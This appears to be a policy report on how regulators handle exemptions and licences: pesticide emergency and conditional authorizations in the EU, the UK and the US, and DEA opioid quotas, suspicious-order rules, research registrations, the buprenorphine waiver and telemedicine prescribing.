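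In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed 17 emergency authorizations that 11 countries had granted for neonicotinoids on sugar beet. It judged all of them justified, because growers had no adequate alternative or the pests might become resistant to the alternatives. Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, counted 236 emergency authorizations for banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. These findings are compatible, because each authorization can be reasonable even if together they undo much of the ban.

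The group, with a Belgian association and a beekeeper, challenged six authorizations in Belgium, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. On January 19, 2023, the court ruled that a country may not use an emergency authorization to allow a seed treatment when the EU has expressly prohibited the sale and use of seeds treated with that product. Within days, France gave up its planned exemption for the 2023 beet crop. The ruling worked where case-by-case review had not, because the court had to decide only whether the EU had banned the treated seeds and did not have to weigh the growers' losses. Governments can still issue emergency authorizations for products without such a ban.

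After leaving the EU, Britain kept the 120-day rule and approved beet seed treated with thiamethoxam, another of the three banned pesticides, for English growers every year from 2021 to 2024. The growers had a strong case, since virus yellows had cut the 2020 crop by about a quarter. But each approval took effect only if a scientific forecast on March 1 predicted that the disease would infect more than a set share of the crop. In 2021 the threshold was 9%. A cold winter had killed many of the aphids that spread the disease, the forecast fell just below the threshold, and nobody sowed the treated seed. The government later raised the threshold, to 65% by 2024, when the forecast was 83% and growers sowed the treated seed.

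The forecast determined whether growers needed the chemical that year, but not whether the benefit was worth the harm to bees. In 2022 and 2023 the government's expert committee on pesticides advised ministers against approval. In January 2025 a new government, elected on a promise to end the use of these chemicals, refused the growers' application.

### Approval before all the data are in

Conditional registration dates from 1978. The EPA had been requiring companies to submit studies for new products that had never been supplied for older rival products, which kept competitors out of the market without making anyone safer. Congress therefore let the agency register a product with incomplete data in three situations: the product is much like one already on sale, it adds a use for a known chemical, or it contains a new active ingredient and the company has not had time to produce some of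 the data. For a new ingredient, the EPA must also find that use in the meantime won't cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest.

In 2013 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, claimed that as many as 65% of the more than 16,000 pesticide products on the market had entered it through conditional registration. A GAO audit that August, *EPA Should Take Steps to Improve Its Oversight of Conditional Registrations*, found that the true number was unknown. The EPA's database could not change a product's status after the company had supplied the missing studies, so the product stayed listed as conditional. Staff had also used the category for products that only needed new wording on the packet. Both errors inflate the total, and most of the products in the 65% were probably not missing any important safety study.

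The audit's more damaging finding was that the EPA had no reliable way to track whether companies had submitted the required studies on time, or whether its own staff had reviewed them. The GAO warned that a product could stay on sale for years without its studies being submitted or reviewed. The dispute over the total therefore matters less than it seems. A few hundred products with real gaps in their data would matter more than ten thousand with clerical ones, and the EPA could not tell which products had real gaps.

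The EPA registered the insecticide clothianidin in 2003 without a field study of its long-term effects on honey bees, on condition that the manufacturer supply one by December 2004. The company got more time and submitted the study in 2006. EPA scientists accepted it in 2007, and the agency lifted the condition in 2010. Later that year its scientists reviewed the study again and downgraded it, partly because the treated and untreated fields were so close together that bees could have fed in both. By then farmers had been sowing treated seed for seven years, and the chemical was used on a large share of American corn.

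The EPA had prepared better with flubendiamide, an insecticide registered in 2008. As a condition of registration, Bayer, one of the companies behind it, had agreed to withdraw the product if the EPA found that it posed an unreasonable risk. In January 2016 the EPA found that it did, because it endangered small freshwater animals, but Bayer refused to withdraw it. The law gives the holder of a conditional registration only a narrow hearing, mainly on whether it has met the conditions, and the EPA's appeals board upheld the cancellation that July. A company may well break such a promise, but the promise let the EPA cancel the product in six months without having to prove the whole scientific case again.

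Courts can also overturn the public-interest finding. In 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the conditional registration of a silver-based preservative for fabrics and plastics. The EPA had reasoned that the product would reduce the total amount of silver in the environment because manufacturers would switch to it from products containing more silver, but the agency had only assumed that they would switch.

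The evidence supports a fixed limit on renewals of an emergency exemption, because an authority that judges each renewal separately will find a reason to grant it. Renewals within that limit should normally require an application for an ordinary licence, and public money should fund the studies where no company has a reason to pay for them. Each exemption should cap the quantity used, require a published report of actual use and, where possible, depend on a measurable trigger that the applicant doesn't control. An authority that grants approval before the evidence is complete should set a due date for each missing study, and the approval should end automatically if a study is late.

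## Limiting quantities and supervising licence holders: prescription opioids

The DEA limits how much of each Schedule I and II drug American companies may make in a year, a cap that pesticide exemptions mostly lack. The cap did not restrain prescription opioids, because the agency kept raising it. Between 2002 and 2013 the limit for oxycodone, the painkiller in OxyContin, rose from 34,482 to 153,750 kilograms, while the rate of opioid overdose deaths nearly doubled.

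### The closed chain

Under the Controlled Substances Act, a medicine such as oxycodone may pass only from one licence holder to another until it reaches a patient. Each of them, starting with the importer of poppy extract, needs a DEA registration. Any loss of the drug from this chain is called diversion, which can happen through theft, forged prescriptions or doctors who sell prescriptions for cash.

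Manufacturers and distributors report their sales of the most strictly controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS, so the agency can trace a shipment of oxycodone from the factory to a particular pharmacy. It can't easily trace the pills beyond the pharmacy, because the records of who prescribed and collected them are in state databases. Some states required the DEA to get a search warrant before it could see these records, and Vermont denied access to all law enforcement, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019).

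The DEA also sets three kinds of quota, described in *Bound by Quota* (Wosińska and Graham, 2026, for the Brookings Institution). An aggregate quota limits how many kilograms of a drug all companies together may make in a year. Manufacturing quotas divide that amount among the factories that make the active ingredient, and procurement quotas limit how much of the ingredient each maker of tablets or vials may buy. The DEA makes about 4,000 quota decisions a year. By law, it must allow enough for the country's medical, scientific and industrial needs, plus exports and reserves. It estimates medical need largely from past sales.

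Supervision is weakest for the largest groups of licence holders. The DEA has about 1.7 million registrants. It inspects manufacturers and distributors before registering them, but it rarely checks doctors. The inspector general found that most field divisions registered any pharmacy with a valid state licence. The application form asks about past misconduct, and several investigators said the DEA approved anyone with a state licence who did not admit to any. A person who lost a registration could reapply the next day. One doctor reapplied after moving to another state, and the DEA granted a new registration despite the concerns of the office that had revoked the first one.

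### Did the quota cause the crisis?

| Year | Oxycodone quota (kilograms) | Opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 people | Of which involved synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 2013 | 153,750 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| 2014 | 149,375 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 2015 | 141,375 | 10.4 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | 139,150 | 13.3 | 6.2 |
| 2017 | 101,500 | 14.9 | 9.0 |
| 2018 | 95,692 | 14.6 | 9.9 |

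The quotas come from the inspector general and the death rates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). People often quote the increase in the quota from 2002 to 2013 as 400%. The inspector general had written that the 2013 quota was over 400% *of* the 2002 quota, and later added a note that the increase was 346%. The review also mistakenly gives 71% a year as the growth in the death rate for all opioids from 2013 to 2017, but that is the CDC's figure for synthetic opioids. The rate for all opioids rose by 89% in total over those four years.

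While the quota was rising, it mostly followed demand. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996 and marketed it largely for chronic pain. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. The DEA estimated medical need from sales, which included the pills that reached "pill mills" (clinics that handed out painkillers with no medical purpose). Diversion in one year therefore raised the estimate of medical need for the next.

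The quota could still have held production down. In the early 2000s the DEA gave Purdue less than it asked for, but then raised the limit for years. The agency told the GAO that it struggled to find a level that would supply patients and also limit abuse. The companies that the quota was supposed to restrain even used it as a defence in many lawsuits, arguing that they had made only as many pills as the DEA permitted, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019).

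The DEA was also slow to lower the quota. Opioid prescribing peaked around 2012, but the first large cut, of 27%, came in 2017. Prescriptions fell by more than 36% between January 2017 and August 2019, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). The quota probably caused little of this decline, since doctors, insurers and state governments were all becoming stricter. By then it also couldn't do much about deaths, because most of the increase in deaths after 2013 came from illegally made fentanyl.

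Limits on pills may have pushed some people dependent on opioids toward heroin and fentanyl. In 2017 a presidential commission mentioned this as a hypothesis, pointing to a harder-to-crush version of OxyContin and a smaller, more expensive supply of prescription opioids. Purdue introduced that version in 2010, before the DEA cut the quota, so the cuts can't have started the shift, though they may have added to it.

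### 76 billion pills

Thousands of local governments sued drug companies over the crisis, and the DEA had to give its ARCOS data to the lawyers. The Washington Post and the owner of West Virginia's Charleston Gazette-Mail went to court to make the data public. In July 2019 the Post published the data for 2006 to 2012, which showed that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, or about 36 a year for each person in the country. The yearly total rose from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion, and about 15% of pharmacies received nearly half of the pills. The Gazette-Mail had already reported in 2016 that distributors sent almost nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400 people.

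So the DEA had a nearly complete record of where the pills went, but it used the record slowly. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, and officials waited for a full year of data before drawing up lists of pharmacies to investigate. A DEA official told the inspector general that they could not spot a problem emerging in 2018 until 2019.

A count of licences would not have revealed the problem. Suppose a county has ten licensed pharmacies, and each dispenses 100,000 pills a year. Ten years later it has eleven, of which nine dispense 150,000 each and two dispense two million each. The number of licences has risen by 10%, while the number of pills has risen by 435%, from one million to 5.35 million. The average of about 486,000 pills per pharmacy reflects this growth but is far from what any of the eleven dispenses. Only the figures for each pharmacy show that two of them dispense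 three-quarters of the pills.

### Reporting suspicious orders

Federal regulations require manufacturers and distributors to watch for suspicious orders and report them to the DEA. Suspicious orders are those that are unusually large or frequent, or that depart substantially from the normal pattern. A company may not ship an order it has reported until it has investigated and resolved the suspicion.

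This definition is easy to get around, even by accident. If a pharmacy increases its order by 5% every month, no order looks unusual next to the previous one, but after three years the pharmacy is buying nearly six times as much. The regulations set no numerical threshold and did not require companies to explain why an order looked suspicious. A distributor also couldn't see how much the same pharmacy was buying from competitors.

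Distributors also had little reason to examine orders closely, because refusing one loses a sale and perhaps a customer. According to the Justice Department, McKesson, one of the three largest distributors, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. McKesson had paid about $13 million in 2008 to settle similar allegations, and it paid $150 million in 2017.

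When a company reported nothing, the DEA could not tell whether it had no suspicious orders or was ignoring them. The agency set up a central database of suspicious orders in 2008, but about nine years later it contained reports from only eight of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Those eight had broken DEA rules before and had signed agreements to report to headquarters. Regulations required the others to report to local offices, but staff could not find these reports when the inspector general asked for them.

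Distributors argue that they were filling orders from licensed pharmacies, which were filling prescriptions from licensed doctors. A federal judge in West Virginia accepted much of this argument in 2022, when he ruled for the three largest distributors in a suit by a city and a county. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2025. The argument has some force for a typical pharmacy, since a distributor doesn't see patients and can't judge a prescription, but very little for the pharmacy in Kermit. If each licence holder may rely on the licence of the next, nobody in the chain is responsible for the total quantity supplied.

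### Suspension orders and the 2016 Act

The DEA can respond to a violation with a warning letter or a written agreement. To revoke a registration, it first issues an order to show cause, and the registrant can usually keep trading until the DEA's administrator makes a final decision. Between 2010 and 2017, the administrator took an average of nearly ten months to decide after receiving a judge's recommendation. The DEA's strongest tool is an immediate suspension order, which stops the registrant's trade in controlled drugs before any hearing.

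| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

Officials gave the inspector general several reasons for the sharp drop in suspensions after 2012. One was that two operations against pill mills in Florida had inflated the earlier numbers. This explains only part of the drop, because DEA suspensions outside Florida also fell, from about 26 a year in 2010 to 2012 to about eight a year in 2013 to 2017.

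Another reason was a court case in February 2012, when a judge temporarily blocked the suspension of a Cardinal Health distribution center because the DEA had not shown why the danger was imminent. He let the suspension go ahead after the agency presented more of its evidence, but he criticized its habit of holding evidence back, and the agency's lawyers became more cautious. DEA investigators and lawyers also got on badly. A former acting administrator called their relationship "toxic", and field offices became reluctant to propose suspensions.

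The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which became law in April 2016, defined for the first time the "imminent danger to the public health or safety" that the DEA already had to show before suspending a registrant. The DEA now had to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that someone would die, suffer serious injury or abuse a drug unless it suspended the registration. The Act also let registrants facing revocation submit a corrective plan.

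Representative Tom Marino of Pennsylvania was the Act's main sponsor in the House, and Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah negotiated the final text. Trade groups for distributors and chain pharmacies lobbied for the Act, and both houses passed it without a recorded vote. In October 2017 The Washington Post and the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that a former DEA lawyer who had gone to work for the industry had helped write an early version. Joseph Rannazzisi, who had run the DEA's diversion office until 2015, told them that the law protected the companies he had been investigating. Marino withdrew as President Trump's nominee for drug czar within days. Hatch replied that the DEA had agreed to the final wording. Supporters said that companies needed a clear standard, because a sudden suspension could cut off patients with genuine prescriptions.

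The DEA's chief administrative law judge, John Mulrooney, argued in a law review article that the agency could now hardly ever suspend a distributor or manufacturer. He reasoned that it would struggle to show an immediate threat, because these companies' pills go to pharmacies and then patients before anyone is hurt. Robert Patterson, a former acting administrator, saw a smaller problem. He told the inspector general that investigators would have to hand over their evidence quickly, because year-old harm would no longer justify a suspension.

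The fall from 59 suspensions to five happened before the Act passed, so the Act can't have caused it. But the Act may have made it harder for the DEA to return to its earlier practice, particularly against large distributors, and Mulrooney's reasoning about them is persuasive. Congress also raised the standard for suspending opioid suppliers during an opioid epidemic, which is unusual and is reasonable evidence of industry influence, even though the DEA did not block the final text.

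### Stricter rules after 2018

In 2018 the DEA made diversion an explicit factor in its quota regulations. The SUPPORT Act, a broad law on the opioid crisis enacted that October, requires the DEA to estimate how much fentanyl, oxycodone, hydrocodone, oxymorphone and hydromorphone is diverted and to reduce each drug's quota accordingly. The law also defined suspicious orders and addressed how companies report them. Distributors can now look up whether a pharmacy is also buying from other distributors.

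To estimate diversion, the DEA counts prescriptions with warning signs, such as the patient visiting many doctors or paying cash. Patients object that someone may pay cash because they have lost their insurance, or change doctors because their previous one retired. The agency replies that few legitimate prescriptions would meet its criteria.

The oxycodone quota was about 54,000 kilograms in 2024, roughly a third of its peak. For 2026, the DEA cut the oxycodone quota by over 6% but raised the morphine quota by 10.5%, according to *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move* (Anson, 2026).

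Lawsuits may have changed distributors' behavior more than the quotas did. In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen finalized a settlement with most of the states. They agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, pool their data on pharmacies' orders, and stop and report suspicious orders. The DEA received 5,044 comments on its 2026 quotas, many from patients who couldn't fill their prescriptions. Some blamed order limits that distributors had imposed on pharmacies since the settlements. A pharmacy that orders more for new hospice patients may look suspicious and lose its supplier, and other distributors may then refuse it too. The DEA replied in *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) that its quotas set no limits on pharmacies and that the FDA lists no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone. Even if both statements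 are true, patients can go without, because distributors now decide how much each pharmacy may buy. Pharmacies have no right to a hearing before a judge over these decisions, as they would over a DEA refusal.

### Do quotas cause shortages?

Manufacturers have blamed quotas for shortages for more than a decade. GAO's *Shortages of Drugs Containing Controlled Substances* (2015) concluded that the DEA did not run the quota process effectively. The agency had missed its own deadlines every year from 2001 to 2014, according to Pain News Network's *DEA Missed Deadline for Opioid Production Quotas. Will It Worsen Shortages?* The DEA denied that this caused shortages. It published the 2026 quotas 35 days late.

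The shortage of stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is the best test. The FDA announced a shortage of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, in October 2022, after production delays at its largest manufacturer and a rise in prescribing. Doctors moved patients to similar drugs, Concerta and Vyvanse, which also ran short and were still on the shortage list when Wosińska and Graham published their study in February 2026.

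The DEA had a good first defence, which was that companies were not using all the quota they had. In August 2023 it and the FDA asked manufacturers to use their whole quota or give up the rest (Al-Faruque 2023, *FDA, DEA asks stimulant makers to boost production*). The agencies said that amphetamine makers had sold only about 70% of what their 2022 quotas allowed. If so, the national limit was not what restricted their sales.

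But a company's individual quota can limit supply even when the national aggregate quota doesn't. Suppose patients need 90 kilograms of a drug and the aggregate quota is 100, with 60 for company A and 40 for company B. A's production line fails and it makes only 20. B has the machines to make 70 but is allowed to make only 40. Patients get 60 kilograms, a third less than they need, while 40 kilograms of A's quota go unused. If the DEA estimated next year's need from this year's sales alone, it would arrive at 60 kilograms.

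According to Wosińska and Graham, the DEA has generally held that it can't reassign a company's quota unless the company volunteers to give it up. Companies also often receive only part of their quota in January and have to apply for more during the year. A batch of active ingredient takes three or four months to make, and turning it into tablets takes weeks or months more, so quota that arrives in the autumn may expire on December 31 before the company can use it.

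Two changes in 2023 probably made recovery harder. The DEA lowered the limit on how much of a drug most companies may keep in stock from 50% of a year's shipments to 40% or 35%, and it split each factory's quota into smaller categories. In 2024 it tried issuing procurement quotas every quarter, but dropped this within months because late decisions threatened the supply of morphine.

The DEA has raised the limits several times. After an earlier stimulant shortage in 2011 and 2012, it increased the amphetamine quota from 25,300 kilograms to as much as 49,000 by 2014, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. In September 2024 it raised the quota for the active ingredient of Vyvanse by about 24%, according to the drug policy magazine Filter. A year later it raised one amphetamine quota from 21,200 kilograms to 26,500, but the agency said that the old limit already covered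 medical demand and that the increase was for product development, according to Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* (2025). The DEA's list of notices (2026) includes an order of November 10 that adjusts four quotas, three of them for ADHD stimulants, under the law's drug-shortage provision.

The national limit therefore probably did not start the stimulant shortage, but the DEA's way of dividing it up seems to have prolonged it. Shortages of opioid injections for hospitals also suggest a problem with how the limit is divided rather than with its size. Morphine, fentanyl and hydromorphone injections have all been in shortage, even though opioid injections for hospitals use less than 5% of the opioid quotas and fit easily under the national limit.

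In 2026 the DEA proposed collecting more data on manufacturers' production cycles. In a comment letter published by Brookings (2026), health economists replied that more data would not fix the real problems, which were complexity and delay. In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, Wosińska proposes moving the quotas to the FDA, because most diversion happens further down the supply chain, where a limit on factories affects patients and dealers alike. The opioid crisis supports her claim about diversion. It is less clear that the FDA would have held down the oxycodone quota in the 2000s, since it would have faced the same rising sales and doctors who said their patients needed the drug.

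The evidence supports limiting the total quantity that licence holders handle, and basing the limit on an estimate of legitimate need that does not treat past sales as proof of that need. The authority should track each holder's volume in one up-to-date database and investigate any holder that passes a fixed threshold, instead of relying on reports from companies that profit from the sales. It should be able to suspend a dangerous holder immediately, with a prompt hearing afterwards. It should also be able to move unused allowance quickly between holders, so that a strict limit does not leave legitimate users without supplies.

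## Keeping the lawful route usable: research drugs and addiction treatment

The DEA freely gave out licences to handle painkillers and supervised the licence holders poorly. Under the same Act, the agency and Congress made some other exceptions so narrow that they shut out people with good reasons to use them. Scientists waited years to study cannabis, and most doctors never qualified to prescribe one of the best medicines for opioid addiction. A licence for prescribing controlled drugs online existed only in the statute for 18 years.

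### Permission to study a Schedule I drug

A doctor's ordinary DEA registration also covers research with drugs in Schedules II to V, but Schedule I research needs its own registration. Suppose a psychiatrist wants to test whether psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, helps people stop smoking. She needs the FDA's agreement to a human trial of an unapproved drug, an ethics board's approval, a state permit in some states, and a DEA registration that covers psilocybin. The DEA sends her study plan to the federal health department, which judges the plan's merit and her competence. DEA investigators may also inspect where she will store the drug.

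DEA regulations have given the two agencies a total of 38 days to handle a complete application. In 2020, Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration.

### One farm for the whole country

Cannabis researchers also had only one lawful American grower, the University of Mississippi, from 1968 to 2021. It worked under a federal contract that NIDA later managed. NIDA's job is to study drug abuse, and a spokeswoman told The New York Times in 2010 that it generally did not fund research into the plant's medical benefits. From 1999 to 2015, privately funded researchers who wanted the university's cannabis also needed approval from a special Public Health Service panel.

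In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to become a second grower. In 2007 a DEA judge recommended approval, finding the existing supply inadequate and the risk of diversion minimal. The DEA rejected his application in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the rejection in 2013. In 2016 the agency invited new growers to apply, but it approved none until 2021, after one applicant had sued over the delay. The Justice Department had meanwhile concluded that the DEA's plans did not satisfy the 1961 drug treaty, which requires a government agency to control the purchase of the crop.

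The monopoly limited what scientists could learn. *Compromised External Validity* (Vergara et al., 2017) compared the government's cannabis with products sold in states that had legalized the drug, and found it weaker and less varied. A trial of smoked cannabis for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder had the FDA's agreement in 2011 but did not enroll its first volunteer until 2017. Its results, published in 2021, showed that cannabis had worked no better than a placebo in 80 veterans. The strongest cannabis in the trial contained about 12% THC, the main intoxicant, well below the level in many dispensary products. The result may also hold for stronger products, but the trial could not test them.

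The monopoly can't explain all of the missing research, because a firm with a product to patent could avoid the Mississippi farm. The company behind Epidiolex, the epilepsy medicine, grew its cannabis in England and imported the extract for American trials. A university scientist interested in the plant itself usually could not avoid the farm, so the supply rules also held back the trials that the DEA demanded before it would reschedule cannabis.

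Two recent laws have made research easier. The Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, signed in December 2022, gives the DEA 60 days to approve a complete application for cannabis research or ask for more information, but it did not let scientists buy the products dispensaries sell. The 2025 law that permanently controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class also changed the research rules for every Schedule I drug. Under its new "notice" process, described in Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025), a scientist who already has a Schedule I or II research registration can start work 30 days after notifying the DEA. If the scientist has no such registration, the DEA has 45 days to grant one or begin formal proceedings to refuse it.

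This faster route is open only to studies that another federal body has already vetted. Congress's *HALT All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) requires either that the FDA has cleared the drug for human trials or that the health, defense or veterans department runs or funds the study. A cell study funded by a private foundation still has to go through the old procedure.

BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that colleagues at one institution can now share a registration, and that related sites sometimes can too. Research can also continue if a drug enters Schedule I partway through a study, which happens regularly. In May 2026, for example, DEA (2026) permanently put the synthetic cannabinoid CUMYL-PEGACLONE in Schedule I. Scientists who were studying it and already held a registration for another Schedule I drug had 90 days to apply and could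 keep working in the meantime.

### The buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine is an opioid that relieves withdrawal and craving. Its effect on breathing levels off as the dose rises, so a fatal overdose is less likely than with heroin or methadone. Sordo and colleagues pooled cohort studies in a 2017 *BMJ* paper and found 4.3 deaths per 1,000 patients per year during buprenorphine treatment and 9.5 after patients left it. The drug may not account for the whole difference, since people who stay in treatment are probably more stable to begin with.

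For most of the 20th century, American doctors could not prescribe opioids for addiction outside special clinics. The Drug Addiction Treatment Act of 2000 created an exception, known as the waiver, and buprenorphine was the first drug prescribed under it. To get the waiver, a doctor had to take an eight-hour course or hold a qualification in addiction medicine, and notify the health department. The doctor then received a second DEA number that began with an X. Doctors needed no waiver to prescribe oxycodone, a more dangerous drug in a stricter schedule, to any number of patients for pain. Nor did they need one to prescribe buprenorphine for pain.

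| Year | Change to the waiver |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Eight hours of training; at most 30 patients per doctor or group practice |
| 2005 | Limit for group practices removed |
| 2006 | Up to 100 patients after a doctor's first year |
| 2016 | Up to 275 patients for some doctors; nurse practitioners and physician assistants admitted after 24 hours of training |
| 2021 | No training required for treating up to 30 patients |
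| December 2022 | Waiver and patient caps abolished |

Few doctors wanted a waiver to prescribe buprenorphine. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that, as of 2012, 16% of psychiatrists and 3% of primary care doctors held one, and more than 30 million people lived in counties where no doctor did. By the end of 2022, about 130,000 clinicians had a waiver, compared with the DEA's roughly 1.7 million registrants. Only about half of waiver holders wrote at least one prescription between April 2017 and January 2019, according to Duncan and colleagues. Stein and colleagues had earlier found that the typical prescriber treated about 13 patients a month.

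These figures suggest that the caps held back only a minority of busy prescribers. The waiver requirement probably had a bigger effect on doctors who never applied, because the course, the extra DEA number and the prospect of inspections made treating addiction look like a job for specialists. More people got waivers when the rules made more people eligible. Barnett and colleagues found that the number of waiver holders per 100,000 people in rural areas more than doubled between 2016 and 2019, and that nurse practitioners and physician assistants accounted for over half of the increase.

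Congress abolished the waiver on December 29, 2022, and since January 2023 any clinician registered to prescribe Schedule III drugs has been able to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction. Congress replaced the special course for a few prescribers with a one-time requirement that nearly all registered prescribers take eight hours of addiction training. The DEA rule that updated the agency's regulations to match the 2022 law took effect only in July 2026.

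Using pharmacy records, Chua and colleagues (2024) found in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that more clinicians prescribed buprenorphine after the waiver was repealed, but the number of patients receiving it did not rise noticeably. Either the waiver was not the main barrier by 2022, or its effects lasted beyond the repeal. One possible reason is that the 2021 exemption had already let in most of the doctors who were interested. Pharmacies were another obstacle. In an earlier telephone survey of pharmacies in counties with many overdoses, Kazerouni and colleagues found that about one in five would not dispense the drug. Pharmacists have a reason to refuse if they fear that a distributor will treat their opioid orders as suspicious, and the repeal did not change that. Twenty years of special treatment may also have convinced doctors that addiction was not their job.

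### A licence that existed only in the statute

Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, a hydrocodone painkiller. He had bought it from an online pharmacy with a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act, which requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. After that visit, the doctor can prescribe remotely for as long as the treatment is medically legitimate, even if the visit was about something else.

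The Act made seven exceptions to the in-person rule. One covers public health emergencies, and another lets the DEA and the health department jointly define further circumstances. A third was meant to let doctors who regularly need to prescribe remotely apply for a "special registration". The Congressional Research Service's *The Special Registration for Telemedicine* explains that the applicant would have to show a legitimate need and hold a registration in the patient's state, and that the DEA would have to write the rules. Congress set no deadline for these rules. In April 2009 the DEA said it would issue a separate rule, but it did not.

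In October 2018 Congress gave the DEA one year, but the agency missed that deadline too, as the National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *DEA Misses Deadline for Teleprescribing Special Registration* reported at the time. In a later letter published by Rep. Pfluger's office, members of Congress complained that the agency had avoided its legal duty for 16 years.

In March 2020, in response to the pandemic, the DEA used the emergency exception to suspend the in-person rule for every registered prescriber and all drugs in Schedules II to V. When the emergency ended in May 2023, the agency switched to the exception for jointly defined circumstances and kept extending the suspension. DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025) gives the dates of the first four extensions.

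| Issued | In-person rule suspended until |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | End of the public health emergency (May 2023) |
| May 2023 | November 11, 2023, plus a year for existing patients |
| October 2023 | December 31, 2024 |
| November 2024 | December 31, 2025 |
| December 2025 | December 31, 2026 |
| December 2026 | August 15, 2027 |

The last row comes from DEA's permanent rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), which was published on December 2, 2026, more than 18 years after the Act, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most eligible clinicians will be able to apply for a registration that covers Schedules III to V, which include buprenorphine and anti-anxiety drugs such as Xanax. Prescribing Schedule II drugs, such as Adderall, will require a more demanding registration, limited to seven specialties including psychiatry, pediatrics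 and oncology.

*Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that clinicians must also pay $55 for each state where they have patients. The DEA expects to be taking applications by June 15, 2027, and anyone who applies by August 15 can keep prescribing while the agency decides. According to NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, a separate rule lets doctors prescribe the first six months of buprenorphine by telephone without a special registration.

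### Did the missing licence lead to the blanket suspension?

It probably did not cause the original suspension. In March 2020 nearly every doctor and patient was trying to avoid meeting in person, and Congress had already written an exception for such an emergency. A registration meant for "limited circumstances" would have covered only a fraction of those patients.

The missing licence explains the extensions much better. By 2023 the emergency was over, but the DEA had no lawful route to which it could move patients who depended on remote prescribing. It could either keep suspending the rule for everyone or cut those patients off. According to unpublished figures from an outside group, which the agency cited in the fourth extension, about 16% of controlled-drug prescriptions at 258 organizations in 2024 (more than 7 million of 44.6 million) came without an earlier in-person examination.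 In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026), psychiatrist Sid Khurana said that a patient in rural Nevada might have to drive six hours to keep getting treatment. If the DEA had met its 2019 deadline, it could have asked remote prescribers to register during the emergency and ended the suspension soon afterwards.

A working licence might still not have been enough. In March 2023 the DEA proposed permanent rules that would have allowed some remote prescribing without a special registration, and it received 38,369 comments, many asking for changes. Patients who had grown used to the suspension would have resisted a strict licence too. But with a licence in place, the agency would have had a list of prescribers, and the argument would have been over how many people qualified. Without one, it relied on someone else's unpublished estimate of how much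 prescribing the suspension allowed.

### Did strict limits prevent diversion?

The DEA argues that strict rules are needed because easy access feeds the illegal market. People do sell and share buprenorphine, but there is little evidence that this does serious harm. In a survey by Cicero and colleagues (2018) of people who had used diverted buprenorphine, 79% said they had taken it to prevent withdrawal and 67% to stay off other drugs, although about half had also used it to get high. Tanz and colleagues (2023) found buprenorphine in 2.6% of American opioid overdose deaths between July 2019 and June 2021, nearly always with other drugs, and that share did not rise after the DEA let doctors start treatment by telephone.

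France made the same choice much earlier and on a larger scale. From 1995 all French doctors could prescribe buprenorphine without special training, and by 1999 overdose deaths had fallen by 79%, according to Auriacombe and colleagues (2004). France was also expanding methadone treatment and needle exchange, so buprenorphine can't account for the whole decline. Looser rules also did some harm, since some patients injected their tablets, but this was small compared with the fall in deaths.

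Stimulants are a harder case. The DEA's proposed rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2025), argued that the suspension had encouraged companies whose business was diversion. Its main example was a telehealth firm. Prosecutors accused the firm's founder and its clinical president of arranging prescriptions for more than 40 million pills of Adderall and other stimulants in return for monthly subscription fees, and a jury convicted both in November 2025. The DEA also cited a poll in which 75% of doctors felt that telemedicine limited their ability to judge the risk of drug misuse, though it admitted that the laboratory company behind the poll might prefer in-person care.

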